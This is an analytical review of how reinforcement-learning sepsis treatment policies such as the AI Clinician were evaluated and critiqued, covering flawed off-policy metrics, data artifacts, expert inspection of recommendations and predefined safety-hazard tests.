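Researchers could accept conflicting policies if they could reliably pick the best one. Luo and colleagues tested whether the usual metrics make this possible. They ran 17,550 evaluations, covering ten policies, nine metrics, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random seeds. Four of the policies came from RL algorithms, and one from a network trained to imitate doctors. The other five were naive rules that ignored the patient's condition, such as giving everyone the highest dose of both drugs.

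One of the rewards used NEWS2, a score that hospital staff calculate from vital signs to detect deterioration. The software lost points at every step in proportion to the score and lost another point if the patient died, so totals closer to zero are better. These are the results for eight of the policies on the whole test set:

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | The same, averaged over resampled data | Doubly robust |
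|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in the proportions doctors use | −3.78 | −4.73 | −0.30 |
| Random, all doses equally likely | −3.84 | −4.40 | −0.35 |
| Highest dose of both drugs | −4.62 | −4.81 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −5.76 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −4.62 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −3.88 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −4.48 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −5.31 | −0.51 |

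The doctors' actual result was −4.39. In the first column, both random policies beat it, and one of them beats every learned policy. In the last column, every policy beats the doctors by a wide margin, and the policy of giving every patient the highest dose of both drugs ranks second. Doubly robust estimates need either the value model or the model of the doctors' behaviour to be right, and Luo and colleagues found large errors in both.

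The method that won most often also changed with the reward. It was the deep Q-network when the reward used NEWS2, and conservative Q-learning when the reward was based only on survival. With a reward that combined SOFA scores and lactate, imitating doctors won more often than any RL algorithm. A good score also did not mean that the doses were sensible. On a scale of agreement with doctors from 0 to 1, the deep Q-network scored only 0.06, while implicit Q-learning scored 0.34 and had the worst result in the first column.

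The study used simple versions of the RL algorithms, with a single linear layer, so more elaborate networks might have learned better policies. Better networks wouldn't fix the metrics, though, because the naive rules involve no learning and a sound metric should rank them below the doctors.

Luo and colleagues are more hopeful about some groups of patients, whose results they take as a sign that RL could help to individualise treatment. Among patients who improved quickly but erratically, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 on weighted importance sampling, compared with −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for the doctors. The evidence is weak, because they defined the groups by how patients' scores changed over the whole stay. A doctor choosing the first dose can't know which group the patient will belong to, and the treatment partly determines the group. With 12 such groups and three rewards,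 some algorithm was also likely to do well somewhere by chance.

### A sanity check before any ranking

The lead researcher took this work further in a doctoral thesis at Oxford. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, reports what happened after an attempt to improve the model of the doctors' behaviour by calibration, which adjusts the model's probabilities to match how often doctors chose each treatment. Naive policies still beat the doctors under all three rewards. With +100 for survival and −100 for death, weighted importance sampling gave these scores:

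| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 61.54 |
| No drugs | 84.29 |
| Random, all doses equally likely | 86.00 |
| Random, in the proportions doctors use | 86.87 |
| Highest dose of both drugs | −90.47 |

Two of these numbers, 84.29 and 86.87, exactly match the return from a single survivor after 18 and 15 time steps, respectively. So nearly all the weight in each estimate probably fell on one survivor, or on a few whose stays were equally long.

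The AI Clinician scored 84.5 on another database, but with the same rewards, discount factor and type of estimator. A policy that chooses doses at random can evidently score about that high, so such a score can't show on its own that a policy is good.

For a later study of insulin dosing, Luo proposed that researchers trust an evaluation method only if no naive policy appears to outperform clinicians under it. The thesis also proposes training several models of the clinicians' behaviour instead of one, calculating the importance weights under each, and resampling the pooled results 1,000 times to obtain a range. In preliminary results on 8,472 intensive-care stays, the more cautious RL algorithms performed about as well as clinicians, a far more modest claim than the early sepsis papers made.

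The check is easy to run and would have raised doubts about the AI Clinician's evaluation, in which the no-drug policy usually beat the doctors. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a method can rank random dosing below the doctors and still overrate a learned policy that avoids the sickest patients. Pooling several models reduces the effect of each model's errors, but they all learn from the same records and so miss the same confounders.

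### Did the critics replicate the AI Clinician?

Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the AI Clinician to learn why a policy of giving no drugs had scored so well. They asked its developers for the code in October 2018. Months later it had not arrived, so they wrote their own from the published description. They used 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and divided the data into one-hour windows.

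The rebuilt system reproduced the main result. Its best policy scored about 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors. But the critics plotted its advice for one patient and found that it recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour period in which the patient's MAP was below 65.

Komorowski and colleagues denied that this was a replication. They argued that restricting the group to patients who received both drugs removes one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all. They called the plotted patient "cherry-picked" and noted that the doctors had tolerated a MAP of 50 for more than ten hours with little increase in vasopressor, which suggests unusual circumstances not explained in the record.

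They are right that the rebuild was not a replication, which would run the original code on the original patients. The rebuild changed the patients, the time step and the code together, so nobody can tell which change produced the advice to withhold treatment, or whether the AI Clinician would have given it. The rebuild is still a useful test of robustness, like the variations that Lu and colleagues tried. It shows that a policy trained and scored in much the same way can appear far better than the doctors while leaving a dangerously low blood pressure untreated, though one patient can't show how often this happens.

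The two teams also disagreed about access to the code. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that they had received many requests and set up a public website, which went online in January 2019. Jeter and colleagues wrote that they received a link on 4 February, four days before the date on their critique. They doubted that anyone could reproduce the exact group of patients without more guidance on details such as how to handle missing values and which infusions to count.

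Later researchers rebuilt most of the data preparation and found things to correct. Luo and colleagues removed the fluid given in each four-hour window from the description of the patient's state, because that fluid is part of the action the software chooses. They also dropped patients with gaps in their records, because the original preparation had treated the windows on either side of a gap as consecutive.

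### Moving a policy to other hospitals

A policy that is right for one hospital can be wrong for another. Suppose extra fluid raises survival by 6 percentage points in patients with healthy hearts and lowers it by 6 points in patients with heart failure, and the software puts both kinds of patient in the same state. Giving extra fluid to every patient in that state saves two lives per 100 patients in a hospital where two-thirds of them have healthy hearts, but causes two more deaths per 100 where only one-third do.

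Practice also changes over time. MIMIC-III covers admissions from 2001 to 2012, and RL evaluations may not carry over to other settings or newer treatment practices, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*.

The AI Clinician's developers deserve credit for testing their policy on a second database, eRI, but critics objected to how the patients in that test were selected. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that only 2.3% of the original eRI admissions remained, and that the developers had dropped 1.66 million in the first round for missing data. The critics also calculated from the published figures that 83.5% of eligible eRI patients had sepsis, compared with 31.4% in MIMIC-III, and called the eRI figure absurd.

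Komorowski and colleagues replied that the 83.5% figure was calculated without more than 900,000 patients who did not count as having sepsis because they had received no antibiotics or had no samples tested for infection. Including them gives a rate of about 10.4%. This reply is convincing, and it makes the 2.3% less alarming, because many of the missing admissions did not belong in a sepsis study.

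The remaining dispute is about the hospitals excluded because their records were too sparse. Many did not record infusion rates as they changed, and the researchers found more than 10,000 different labels for norepinephrine prescriptions. The researchers saw no reason why a hospital's lack of computer staff should bias a study of how patients respond to fluids. Jeter and colleagues doubted even the records that were included. The developers had expected at least six entries for fluids or vasopressors per day, but all six could fall within one four-hour window and leave the other 20 hours blank.

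Excluding hospitals with poor records was better than guessing at the doses, but it limits the conclusion to hospitals with good electronic records, which may also differ in their staffing and patients. The developers defined sepsis the same way in both databases but timed the data differently. In MIMIC-III, they timed each patient's data from the estimated onset of sepsis. In eRI, they used the first 72 hours in intensive care, for patients whose sepsis began within 36 hours of admission. Patients at the same time step could therefore be at different stages of the illness.

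The critics also pointed out that patients who received much less fluid than the software recommended had far higher mortality in MIMIC-III but not in eRI. Komorowski and colleagues offered three explanations. They expected the software to perform better on patients from the hospital that supplied its training data. The MIMIC-III curve was noisier because it came from only 3,417 patients, compared with 80,257 in eRI. And doctors do not know whether giving too little fluid is harmful, since one randomised trial found signs of benefit from restricting it.

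Noise is a plausible explanation, because few patients lie at the ends of the curve. The third explanation undermines the developers' case, because they had presented lower mortality near the recommended dose as support for the policy. If patients who received far less fluid than recommended did no worse, the eRI records provide no evidence that the extra fluid would have helped them. But the curves are poor evidence for either side, since even random dosing produces similar ones.

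Scoring an existing policy on new patients also does not show whether a policy trained on those patients would give the same advice. Researchers could test this by training a second policy on the eRI patients and checking how often it agrees with the first. If two policies trained in the same way on different hospitals' records gave the same advice to the same patients, that would be better evidence of a real pattern than a high score in both databases.

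### What conflicting policies can have in common

When two policies recommend different doses for the same patient, both doses could be about equally good. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a patient may have several best treatments, but think it unlikely that these would include vastly different doses. There is some evidence that moderately different doses can be about equally good. In the ARISE FLUIDS trial, the two groups did about equally well on very different amounts of fluid.

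This is a problem for the largest claims about RL in sepsis. If the exact dose matters a great deal, most of the conflicting policies must be much worse than the best one, and the usual metrics can't show which one is best. If the dose matters little, many of the policies may be about equally good, but none of them can save many more lives than doctors already do.

A third possibility is that the dose matters greatly for some patients and little for the rest. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for these cases by training policies under many settings and keeping only the recommendations on which the policies agree. Clinicians could then judge whether each recommendation makes sense, and epidemiologists could estimate its effect with more stable methods.

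Agreement can also come from a shared error. In the same study, the LSTM and GRU versions were both five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors to patients with SOFA scores below 5. Doctors commonly gave the sickest patients the highest doses of both treatments, but both versions rarely recommended those doses. The researchers suspected that neither version had properly accounted for how ill the patients were.

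## What experts found when they read the recommendations

Lu and colleagues noticed the lack of high doses for the sickest patients by comparing the software's recommendations with patients' SOFA scores. This method doesn't require estimating a policy's value, so it avoids the problems of importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation. A doctor can often see at once that a dose is strange. Finding out why the software recommended it takes longer but is worthwhile, because the dose could be a mistake or could reflect something doctors have overlooked.

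### Too little treatment and too many breathing tubes

Gottesman and colleagues saw their algorithm recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, and they traced this to a gap in the data. Suppose 100 patients in one state all received high doses and 60 of them died. If survival counts as +100 and death as −100, the high dose has a value of about −20. Many programs start untried actions at a value of zero, which would make withholding treatment look better than treating. The error would remain because the records include no untreated patients in that state.

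Unlike confounding by severity, this problem would remain even if researchers measured severity more accurately, because there would still be no untreated patients of the same severity to compare. Researchers can prevent the error by excluding treatments that doctors rarely used in a given state, as the AI Clinician's developers did by requiring at least five occurrences.

The excess of breathing tubes came from the short list of actions. This explanation is unusually well supported, because the excess disappeared when the researchers lengthened the list.

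### An untreated patient with low blood pressure

Jeter and colleagues gave two explanations for why their rebuilt AI Clinician left one patient's low blood pressure untreated for hours. First, the software received no reward for correcting low blood pressure. Second, treatment and death occur together in the records of very sick patients, so the software could learn to avoid treating such patients.

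Komorowski and colleagues objected that the rebuild was a different model. They also wrote that even with the right model, a single selected patient would be "proof-by-example", since outliers are always to be expected in living systems. They suspected a reason outside the record, because the patient's doctors had themselves tolerated a MAP of 50 for hours, and thought that perhaps the patient should not have been in the training data. They added that cases like this were another reason to test the AI Clinician prospectively before using it.

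Jeter and colleagues did not say how they chose the patient, or whether the doctors' notes in MIMIC-III explained the low pressure. But the point about unusual patients also applies to the AI Clinician. Its developers said they had not excluded such patients from their data, so their software may have learned from other decisions whose reasons were not recorded in the data.

### Vasopressors for patients close to death

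Nanayakkara and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. They trained neural networks on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using one-hour steps and nine actions that combined three levels of fluid with three of vasopressor. The networks consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, and did so more often as death approached. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and that share fell steeply in the last ten hours.

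The researchers checked in four ways whether their method had created the difference:

- They trained networks without the extra weight they had given to records from shortly before death.
- They used a different learning algorithm.
- They allowed a vasopressor only if a set percentage of the separately trained networks agreed on it.
- They averaged the networks' value estimates, giving more weight to networks trained on more patients.

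The pattern remained each time and also appeared in patients the researchers had kept out of the training data, so it probably did not come from one algorithm or an unlucky training run. But every version learned from the same records, so these checks could not detect information missing from the records.

Nanayakkara and colleagues suggested that the missing fact might be a decision to stop life-prolonging treatment. Families often make this decision after talking with the doctors, and the training data did not mark it. If doctors then stop the vasopressor and the patient dies, the data show only that death followed the lack of a drug. This would fit the steep fall in doctors' use of vasopressors during the last ten hours. The AI Clinician's developers had tried to exclude such patients for the same reason.

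Up to 48 hours before a patient died, the networks also rated "no treatment" as more likely than the other options to end in death. The researchers took this as a sign that even an hour without treatment can be fatal for these patients, but decisions to stop treatment that weren't marked in the data could produce some of the same pattern. The researchers proposed only that more frequent vasopressors might help, and did not conclude that doctors were wrong. A vasopressor is ordinary advice for a patient with failing circulation, so a doctor might have no reason to suspect that the software had learned it from a misleading pattern.

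### Comparing simulated patients with real ones

As evidence that the AI Clinician's decisions made clinical sense, its developers had trained a separate model to predict when the policy would give each drug, and listed the measurements that contributed most to the predictions. Jeter and colleagues objected by imagining a policy that follows the doctors when patients have few other illnesses and withdraws treatment when they have many. Other illnesses would rank near the top of the list, which looks sensible, but the list would not show that patients with many of them lose treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that they meant the list to show which factors influence decisions overall, and agreed that it cannot explain the advice for an individual patient.

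To examine individual recommendations, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code, using 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III. The system contains a table of transition probabilities, so it can simulate a course for any patient. The policy picks a dose, the program draws the next state from the table, and this repeats until the simulated patient survives or dies, or 20 steps have passed. The team generated five simulated courses from the same starting point and compared them with the patient's real measurements and full clinical notes.

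Nobody can read thousands of patients' notes, so Ji and colleagues used two rules to find surprising cases. Under the first, they looked for states in which the software recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave and doctors had chosen the recommended action at most 1% of the time. Fifteen states met the 1% condition. Under the second, they looked for starting states in which simulated patients did far better than real ones. The team expected flaws in the model to be more common at these extremes, and examined one patient found by each rule.

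The patient selected for aggressive treatment was a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. Most measurements in her state were normal. Doctors most often gave patients in this state 30 mL of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep an intravenous line open, and no vasopressor. The software recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min. Scans had already shown signs of fluid on her lungs, and that treatment would probably have increased the risk of more collecting there. Her doctors later gave her drugs to remove fluid, and she went home in good condition five days after the operation.

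Her simulated courses were also strange. In most of the five, she left intensive care while still on the vasopressor, and in two she left within four hours of receiving it. Her simulated blood pressure hardly changed in the step after the first dose, although vasopressors take effect within half an hour.

Ji and colleagues mention no infection in their account of the patient's notes. The study counted antibiotics and laboratory tests as signs of suspected infection. Surgical patients often receive antibiotics as a precaution, so this definition may have included some patients without sepsis.

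The patient selected for a surprisingly good predicted outcome was a man who had collapsed because of a large lung tumour. He also had pneumonia, and doctors drained more than a litre of fluid from around his lung. He, his family and his doctors later decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died. In all five simulated courses, he received only restrained doses of fluid and vasopressor and was alive after 90 days. Two of those courses ended within four hours, although the average stay in intensive care is 3.3 days. The simulated patient's state did not include his cancer, which neither treatment could have cured at any dose.

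### Tracing the faults through the whole dataset

Ji and colleagues acknowledged that two patients could not prove that anything was fundamentally wrong with the model, so they used the odd cases as leads and counted how often the same things happened across the data. No one had done this in the earlier dispute over a single patient.

**Early discharge.** The AI Clinician's developers cut each record off after 20 steps and added an artificial final step to survival or death, based on whether the patient was alive at 90 days. Many patients were still in intensive care when their records stopped. The transition table does not record how long a patient has been in intensive care, so it spreads these endings over the whole stay instead of placing them at step 20.

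Suppose every patient's record lasted exactly 20 steps. A table that doesn't track elapsed time would give every patient a 5% chance of leaving at each step, because one recorded step in 20 is the last. Simulated stays would still average 20 steps if the program didn't cut them short, but 23% would end within the first five steps and 36% would last longer than 20.

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues had cited the average length of simulated stays, 14.51 steps compared with 14.42 in the data, as evidence that the table was accurate. Ji and colleagues pointed out that averages can hide this fault. Real stays were most often of middling length, while in stays simulated under the doctors' own policy, the shortest lengths were the most common and longer ones were steadily rarer. Early discharge can also raise a policy's predicted value, because the discount factor makes a quick recovery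 worth more than a slow one. This may help explain why Gottesman and colleagues' similar model gave a value that was possible only if patients' stays were much shorter.

**Rare vasopressor doses.** The software recommended the high doses for the surgical patient because all six patients who had received them in her state had survived. Of the patients who received the common treatment, 148 survived and 13 died, a survival rate of 92%. If the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. Six cases were enough to meet the developers' minimum of five occurrences.

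Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states in which doctors had used the recommended action least often. On average, the data for each state contained 6.4 examples of the recommended action, compared with 154.5 of the doctors' most common choice. These states accounted for 26.2% of the transitions in the training data. Doctors most often gave no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states, but the software recommended one in 87, and a large dose in 49.

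Chance could produce much of this pattern. Twenty of the 25 actions include a vasopressor and ten include a large dose, so a program choosing actions at random would give a vasopressor in about 80 of the 100 states and a large dose in about 40. Small samples may therefore explain part of the AI Clinician's general tendency to recommend vasopressors, which its developers had seen as support for starting the drugs early.

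**Discharge on vasopressors.** Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors and watch them for a while before they leave intensive care. Among patients whose records ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% of real patients appeared to be on a vasopressor in their last step, compared with 52.8% of simulated ones. Ji and colleagues suspected that the cause was the data's four-hour windows, which keep only the highest dose. A patient who came off the drug early in the last window would appear to have left still on it. If a few such patients recovered quickly, an algorithm trained to maximize value could learn to give vasopressors up to discharge often, because of a recording error.

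Each explanation suggests a fix, such as removing the artificial endings, requiring more patients per treatment or using shorter windows. Ji and colleagues did not retrain the system with these fixes, so their explanations have less support than Gottesman and colleagues' explanation of the breathing tubes.

### A policy with 19 situations

Another way to make inspection manageable is to build a policy that doctors can read in full. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes such a policy for low blood pressure, developed using 15,653 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. The policy chose between no treatment, fluids, a vasopressor or both, but did not specify doses.

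The program first used doctors' treatment choices to learn a measure of how similar patients were. It then looked for groups of similar patients with a MAP below 65 whose doctors had often chosen different treatments. This reduced 102,844 time points to 19 groups, which the researchers call decision regions. The program recommends treatments only in these regions and follows doctors' usual practice everywhere else. For each region, charts show the patients' average measurements, the doctors' choices, and how patients changed after each treatment.

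Zhang and colleagues trained three policies with different rewards, one based on survival 30 days after admission, one on the probability of death at each step, and one mainly on mean arterial pressure. All three scored higher than current practice when evaluated with weighted importance sampling. Their effective sample sizes stayed fairly high, at 705 to 785 compared with 1,000 for current practice, because the policies rarely depart from what doctors do. The researchers treated the scores as a reason to inspect the recommendations, since a high score does not establish that a policy is effective or safe.

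Some of the advice made sense to them. The policies recommended less treatment for patients with higher blood pressure, and were slightly more conservative than doctors overall. These regions showed the clearest differences:

| Region | Patients | Doctors' choice | Software's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Slightly low MAP, other measurements mostly normal | A vasopressor, with or without fluid | No treatment, under two of the three rewards |
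| 6 | Large recent doses of both treatments, high oxygen needs | A vasopressor, with or without fluid | Both |
| 7 | Large recent doses of vasopressor | More often a vasopressor alone | Both |
| 17 and 18 | Most severe low pressure, high lactate | Divided | No treatment, under two of the three rewards |

Zhang and colleagues thought that doctors in region 2 might be reacting to the blood pressure alone, and that waiting could be reasonable. In region 6, they thought the doctors had good reason to be cautious, because more fluid could enter the patients' lungs. The software seemed to give past doses less weight than doctors did.

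The advice for regions 17 and 18 resembles the minimal treatment that Gottesman and colleagues saw recommended for the sickest patients. But this method considers only treatments that doctors used fairly often in similar patients, so a complete lack of data cannot be the cause. Zhang and colleagues suggested that these patients were likely to do badly whatever doctors did, and that the algorithm therefore estimated little benefit from treating them.

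Nanayakkara and colleagues' networks, trained on records from the same database, recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. The two studies covered different groups of patients, but their advice for the sickest was opposite. Doctors could find a plausible reason for either recommendation, so finding one is weak evidence that the advice is right.

### Blood pressure or survival as the goal

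In region 2, the recommendation depended on the reward. The policy rewarded for MAP matched the doctors' tendency to give a vasopressor, while the two policies rewarded for avoiding death recommended giving nothing. Jeter and colleagues and the AI Clinician's developers had disagreed about this choice in 2019.

Jeter and colleagues argued that fluids and vasopressors correct low blood pressure for a short time but do not treat the underlying cause of sepsis. A reward based on blood pressure would therefore measure what the treatments do. Komorowski and colleagues replied that nobody knows the best blood pressure for each patient. They wrote that experienced clinicians often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good", and they cited trials in which treatments improved measurements like blood pressure but worsened survival.

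Trials of a drug that blocks nitric oxide, which relaxes blood vessels in sepsis, strongly support this warning. The drug raised blood pressure in an early trial, according to *Bench to bedside review*. *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock* reports that researchers then gave the drug or a placebo to 797 patients with septic shock. They stopped the trial early because 59% of the treated patients had died within 28 days, compared with 49% of those given the placebo. Software rewarded only for raising blood pressure would probably have favoured this drug, and a doctor reading the software's advice after the early trial might have agreed.

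Trials of higher blood-pressure targets have also been discouraging. SEPSISPAM found no difference in mortality between mean arterial pressure targets of 65–70 and 80–85 mmHg, according to *Heterogeneity in the response to a high vs low mean arterial pressure* (2025). OPTPRESS, a Japanese trial, compared the same ranges in patients aged 65 or over with septic shock. More patients died with the higher target, as reported in *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock* (Wieruszewski and Jozwiak, 2026). The researchers stopped the trial early for that reason, according to UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching series for emergency doctors.

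Wieruszewski and Jozwiak write that very low pressure can still cause irreversible organ damage and death by reducing blood flow to the tissues. They also cite evidence that patients who spend longer below their target pressure have more kidney injury, heart injury and deaths. This could be partly because sicker patients are harder to treat. In a later analysis of OPTPRESS, patients who took at least 12 hours to reach their target, or never reached it, died more often than those who reached it within an hour. All 18 patients who never reached it died, and when they were excluded, the difference in the risk of death over time was no longer significant.

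The Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends an initial mean arterial pressure (MAP) target of 65 mm Hg over higher targets, and suggests a range of 60–65 mm Hg for patients aged 65 or over, based on low-certainty evidence. *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness* describes the usual recommendation of at least 65 mm Hg as disputed, with little support from clinical trials.

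Whether a doctor finds advice implausible therefore depends partly on the guideline in use. If software had recommended no vasopressor for a 75-year-old with a MAP of 62 in 2019, Jeter and colleagues would have had reason to object, because they described any MAP below 65 as pathological. The same patient is within the range that the 2026 guideline suggests. A MAP of 50, like that of the patient in their plot, is well below all of these targets. Uncertainty about targets supports the AI Clinician developers' choice of survival as the reward, but it does not make the rebuilt system's advice to withhold treatment any more acceptable.

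The OPTPRESS results also support Jeter and colleagues' concern about giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, at least in older patients whose doctors use the drugs to raise it further.

Survival is what matters to patients, but it is a difficult reward to learn from. Zhang and colleagues note that death may come long after a treatment and for many other reasons, whereas blood pressure responds to treatment directly. They trained a separate policy with each reward, so doctors can at least see which recommendations depend on the choice of reward.

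### When reviewers can be wrong

Jeter and colleagues argued that the two-thirds of patients who had never received a vasopressor had no need for the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues strongly disagreed, because that argument treats human doctors as the gold standard. They wrote that software might reveal new or uncommon treatment patterns, and cited a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressors improved shock control. Their general point holds despite the later result of ARISE FLUIDS, because reviewers who reject every departure from current practice can never approve an improvement.

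Tracing the cause of a recommendation is fairer than asking only whether it is unusual. The high doses for the surgical patient deserve little trust because they are based on six survivors. If hundreds of comparable patients had done better on the same doses, the advice would be worth investigating even if most doctors disliked it.

Gottesman and colleagues doubted that records could reveal new treatments, and proposed using software to identify the best decisions doctors had made so that other doctors could copy them. Zhang and colleagues' decision regions follow this approach. A policy built this way can improve care where doctors disagree, but it will miss any better treatment that hardly anyone uses.

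Reviewers also see only what the selection method shows them. One of Ji and colleagues' rules selects unusually aggressive treatment, so it would not pick out a patient whose low blood pressure the software left untreated. Their other rule would find that patient only if the model also predicted a surprisingly good outcome. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers could read all 19 regions, but the charts show mainly averages, which can hide an unsuitable recommendation for an individual patient. The charts also lacked doses, so reviewers could not notice when a sensible drug was recommended at a dangerous dose.

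Hindsight can make the software look worse than it is. Ji and colleagues knew about the second patient's cancer and death when they judged the predictions, but his doctors identified the cancer only after further scans. Reviewers could reduce this bias by judging each recommendation using only what the doctors knew at the time, before reading how the patient fared.

Even complete notes may not explain why a doctor and the software disagreed. Zhang and colleagues read the progress notes of 50 patients whose treatment differed from the software's recommendation. They found general plans, such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated", but no reasons for specific actions. Other clinicians then have to guess whether the doctor had information from the bedside that the software didn't have.

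## Tests against hazards and guidelines set in advance

Reviewers who read individual recommendations see only a small sample, and two reviewers may disagree about the same dose. Some researchers have instead defined a dangerous decision before looking at the software's advice, then counted how often the software recommended it. Other researchers can repeat the test on a new version of the software or on another hospital's records.

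### Four dangerous decisions

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tested the AI Clinician against hazards defined in advance. They followed AMLAS, a University of York procedure for assessing the safety of machine learning. A team using AMLAS identifies hazards, or situations that could harm a patient, and turns each into a requirement it can check. The team then tests the software, changes the design where the software fails, and retests. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Jia had pointed out that no fixed rule prevented the AI Clinician from making obviously dangerous decisions, the equivalent of a self-driving car reversing into a wall.

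Doctors disagree about the best doses in sepsis, so the team defined only extreme cases of too little or too much treatment. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which is a rough guide to how full the circulation is. The team applied the definitions to 984,269 time points from MIMIC-III:

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | How often doctors made it |
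|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Too much vasopressor | MAP above 95 | The highest vasopressor level, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Untreated low blood volume | MAP of 55 or less, CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Too much fluid | MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | The highest fluid level, above 240 mL an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

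Doctors made at least one of these unsafe choices at 21,489 time points, and the AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079, about 7% fewer. Because there is no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, the team repeated the comparison with a range of cut-offs. The AI Clinician would have made significantly fewer unsafe choices for every hazard except untreated low blood volume, where the difference could have been due to chance. The significance test treated every time point as independent, although many came from the same patients, so the evidence is weaker than the test results suggest.

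The comparison also assumes that the doctors' choices counted as unsafe were mistakes. Nearly three-quarters of them were failures to treat low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to have low SOFA scores and low lactate, and suggested that doctors may have tolerated the low pressure because the patients were otherwise fairly well. They also acknowledged that some dying patients remained in the data despite their efforts to exclude them. The software's lead was 1,410 decisions, or 9% of the doctors' choices in this category, so a modest number of justified exceptions could account for it.

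Three of the six authors, Komorowski, Gordon and Faisal, had built the AI Clinician, and Komorowski and Gordon supplied the study's clinical expertise. The developers helped choose which hazards to test, and a different group of doctors might have chosen others. Their involvement doesn't make the counts wrong, and other researchers can check them using the available patient records.

### Penalties and fixed rules

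The team then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points, chosen by trial and error, for each unsafe decision in the records. The new policy made 18,929 unsafe choices, 12% fewer than the doctors. This was only 6% fewer than the original software, even though the team had trained the new policy to avoid these same four hazards and counted its unsafe choices on the training data.

The size of the penalty helps to explain why so many unsafe choices remained. If survival still earned +100 and death −100, the two outcomes were 200 points apart, so a 30-point penalty equalled a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival, ignoring the small effect of discounting. The software would therefore still choose a forbidden dose if it estimated that the dose raised the chance of survival by more than that. Estimates based on a handful of patients can easily be wrong by 15 percentage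 points.

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against expressing firm clinical prohibitions only as large negative rewards, because gains elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. A stricter method is an action mask, which removes forbidden treatments from the software's options. Rhee used one in the stroke study to block, for example, antiplatelet drugs for patients with very low platelet counts and all clot-preventing drugs for 24 hours after clot-dissolving treatment. About 6% of the learned policy's choices broke a rule, and the mask corrected all of them.

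A mask would have reduced the AI Clinician's count of unsafe choices to zero, but it would also apply to patients who need an exception. Festor and colleagues mention patients with bleeding around the brain, whose doctors may use vasopressors to keep their blood pressure abnormally high. Someone at the bedside would have to be able to override the mask.

Festor and colleagues concluded that the penalty had improved safety without substantially reducing performance, but their off-policy evaluation can't show whether it affected performance. The median value was 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. On the AI Clinician's original scale, a value of 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients died, but the true figure in MIMIC-III was about 22.5%. A value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died. The middle half of the resampled estimates for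 the original policy were all 99.5, which suggests that a few survivors carried nearly all the weight in the evaluation.

### Hazards missing from the list

Tests against a list of hazards can miss risks that are not on it. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) had identified another risk two years earlier, when they used the AI Clinician as an example in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an analysis of safety and accountability. They warned that the system might change a vasopressor dose suddenly, against usual practice, because it ignores a patient's previous states when it chooses a dose. They also noted that hospital computers cannot record some fluid losses, so the software might recommend more fluid for a patient whom a doctor can see is already overloaded.

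In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) measured the first of these risks in a related system. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant went through each step of treatment using the prompts omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late and incorrect. They identified six hazards for vasopressors, including a sudden change of dose. The body clears the vasopressor norepinephrine within minutes, so a sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse, while a sharp increase can cause dangerously high pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm.

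They then tested a deep Q-network that, like Raghu and colleagues' early system, earned rewards for falling SOFA scores and lactate. The network would have given 35% of the 2,160 test patients at least one jump of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min between consecutive doses, compared with 3% under their doctors. They added the latest change in dose to the patient's state and penalised large jumps during training, which reduced the share to 8%. They judged this close enough to doctors' practice to meet their requirement, although it was nearly three times the doctors' rate.

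Jia and Habli also worked on the 2022 study, but its four hazards did not include sudden dose changes. The AI Clinician could therefore have passed all four tests while raising and lowering vasopressor doses dangerously from one step to the next.

Comparing the software's doses with those of several doctors can reveal faults that nobody thought to list. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, showed three consultants the records of 10 patients and asked them to enter the doses they would give and how uncertain they were. The AI Clinician's vasopressor dose fell outside all three consultants' ranges in 23% of decisions, compared with 3% for the dose the patient had received. For fluids, the figures were 10% and 13%.

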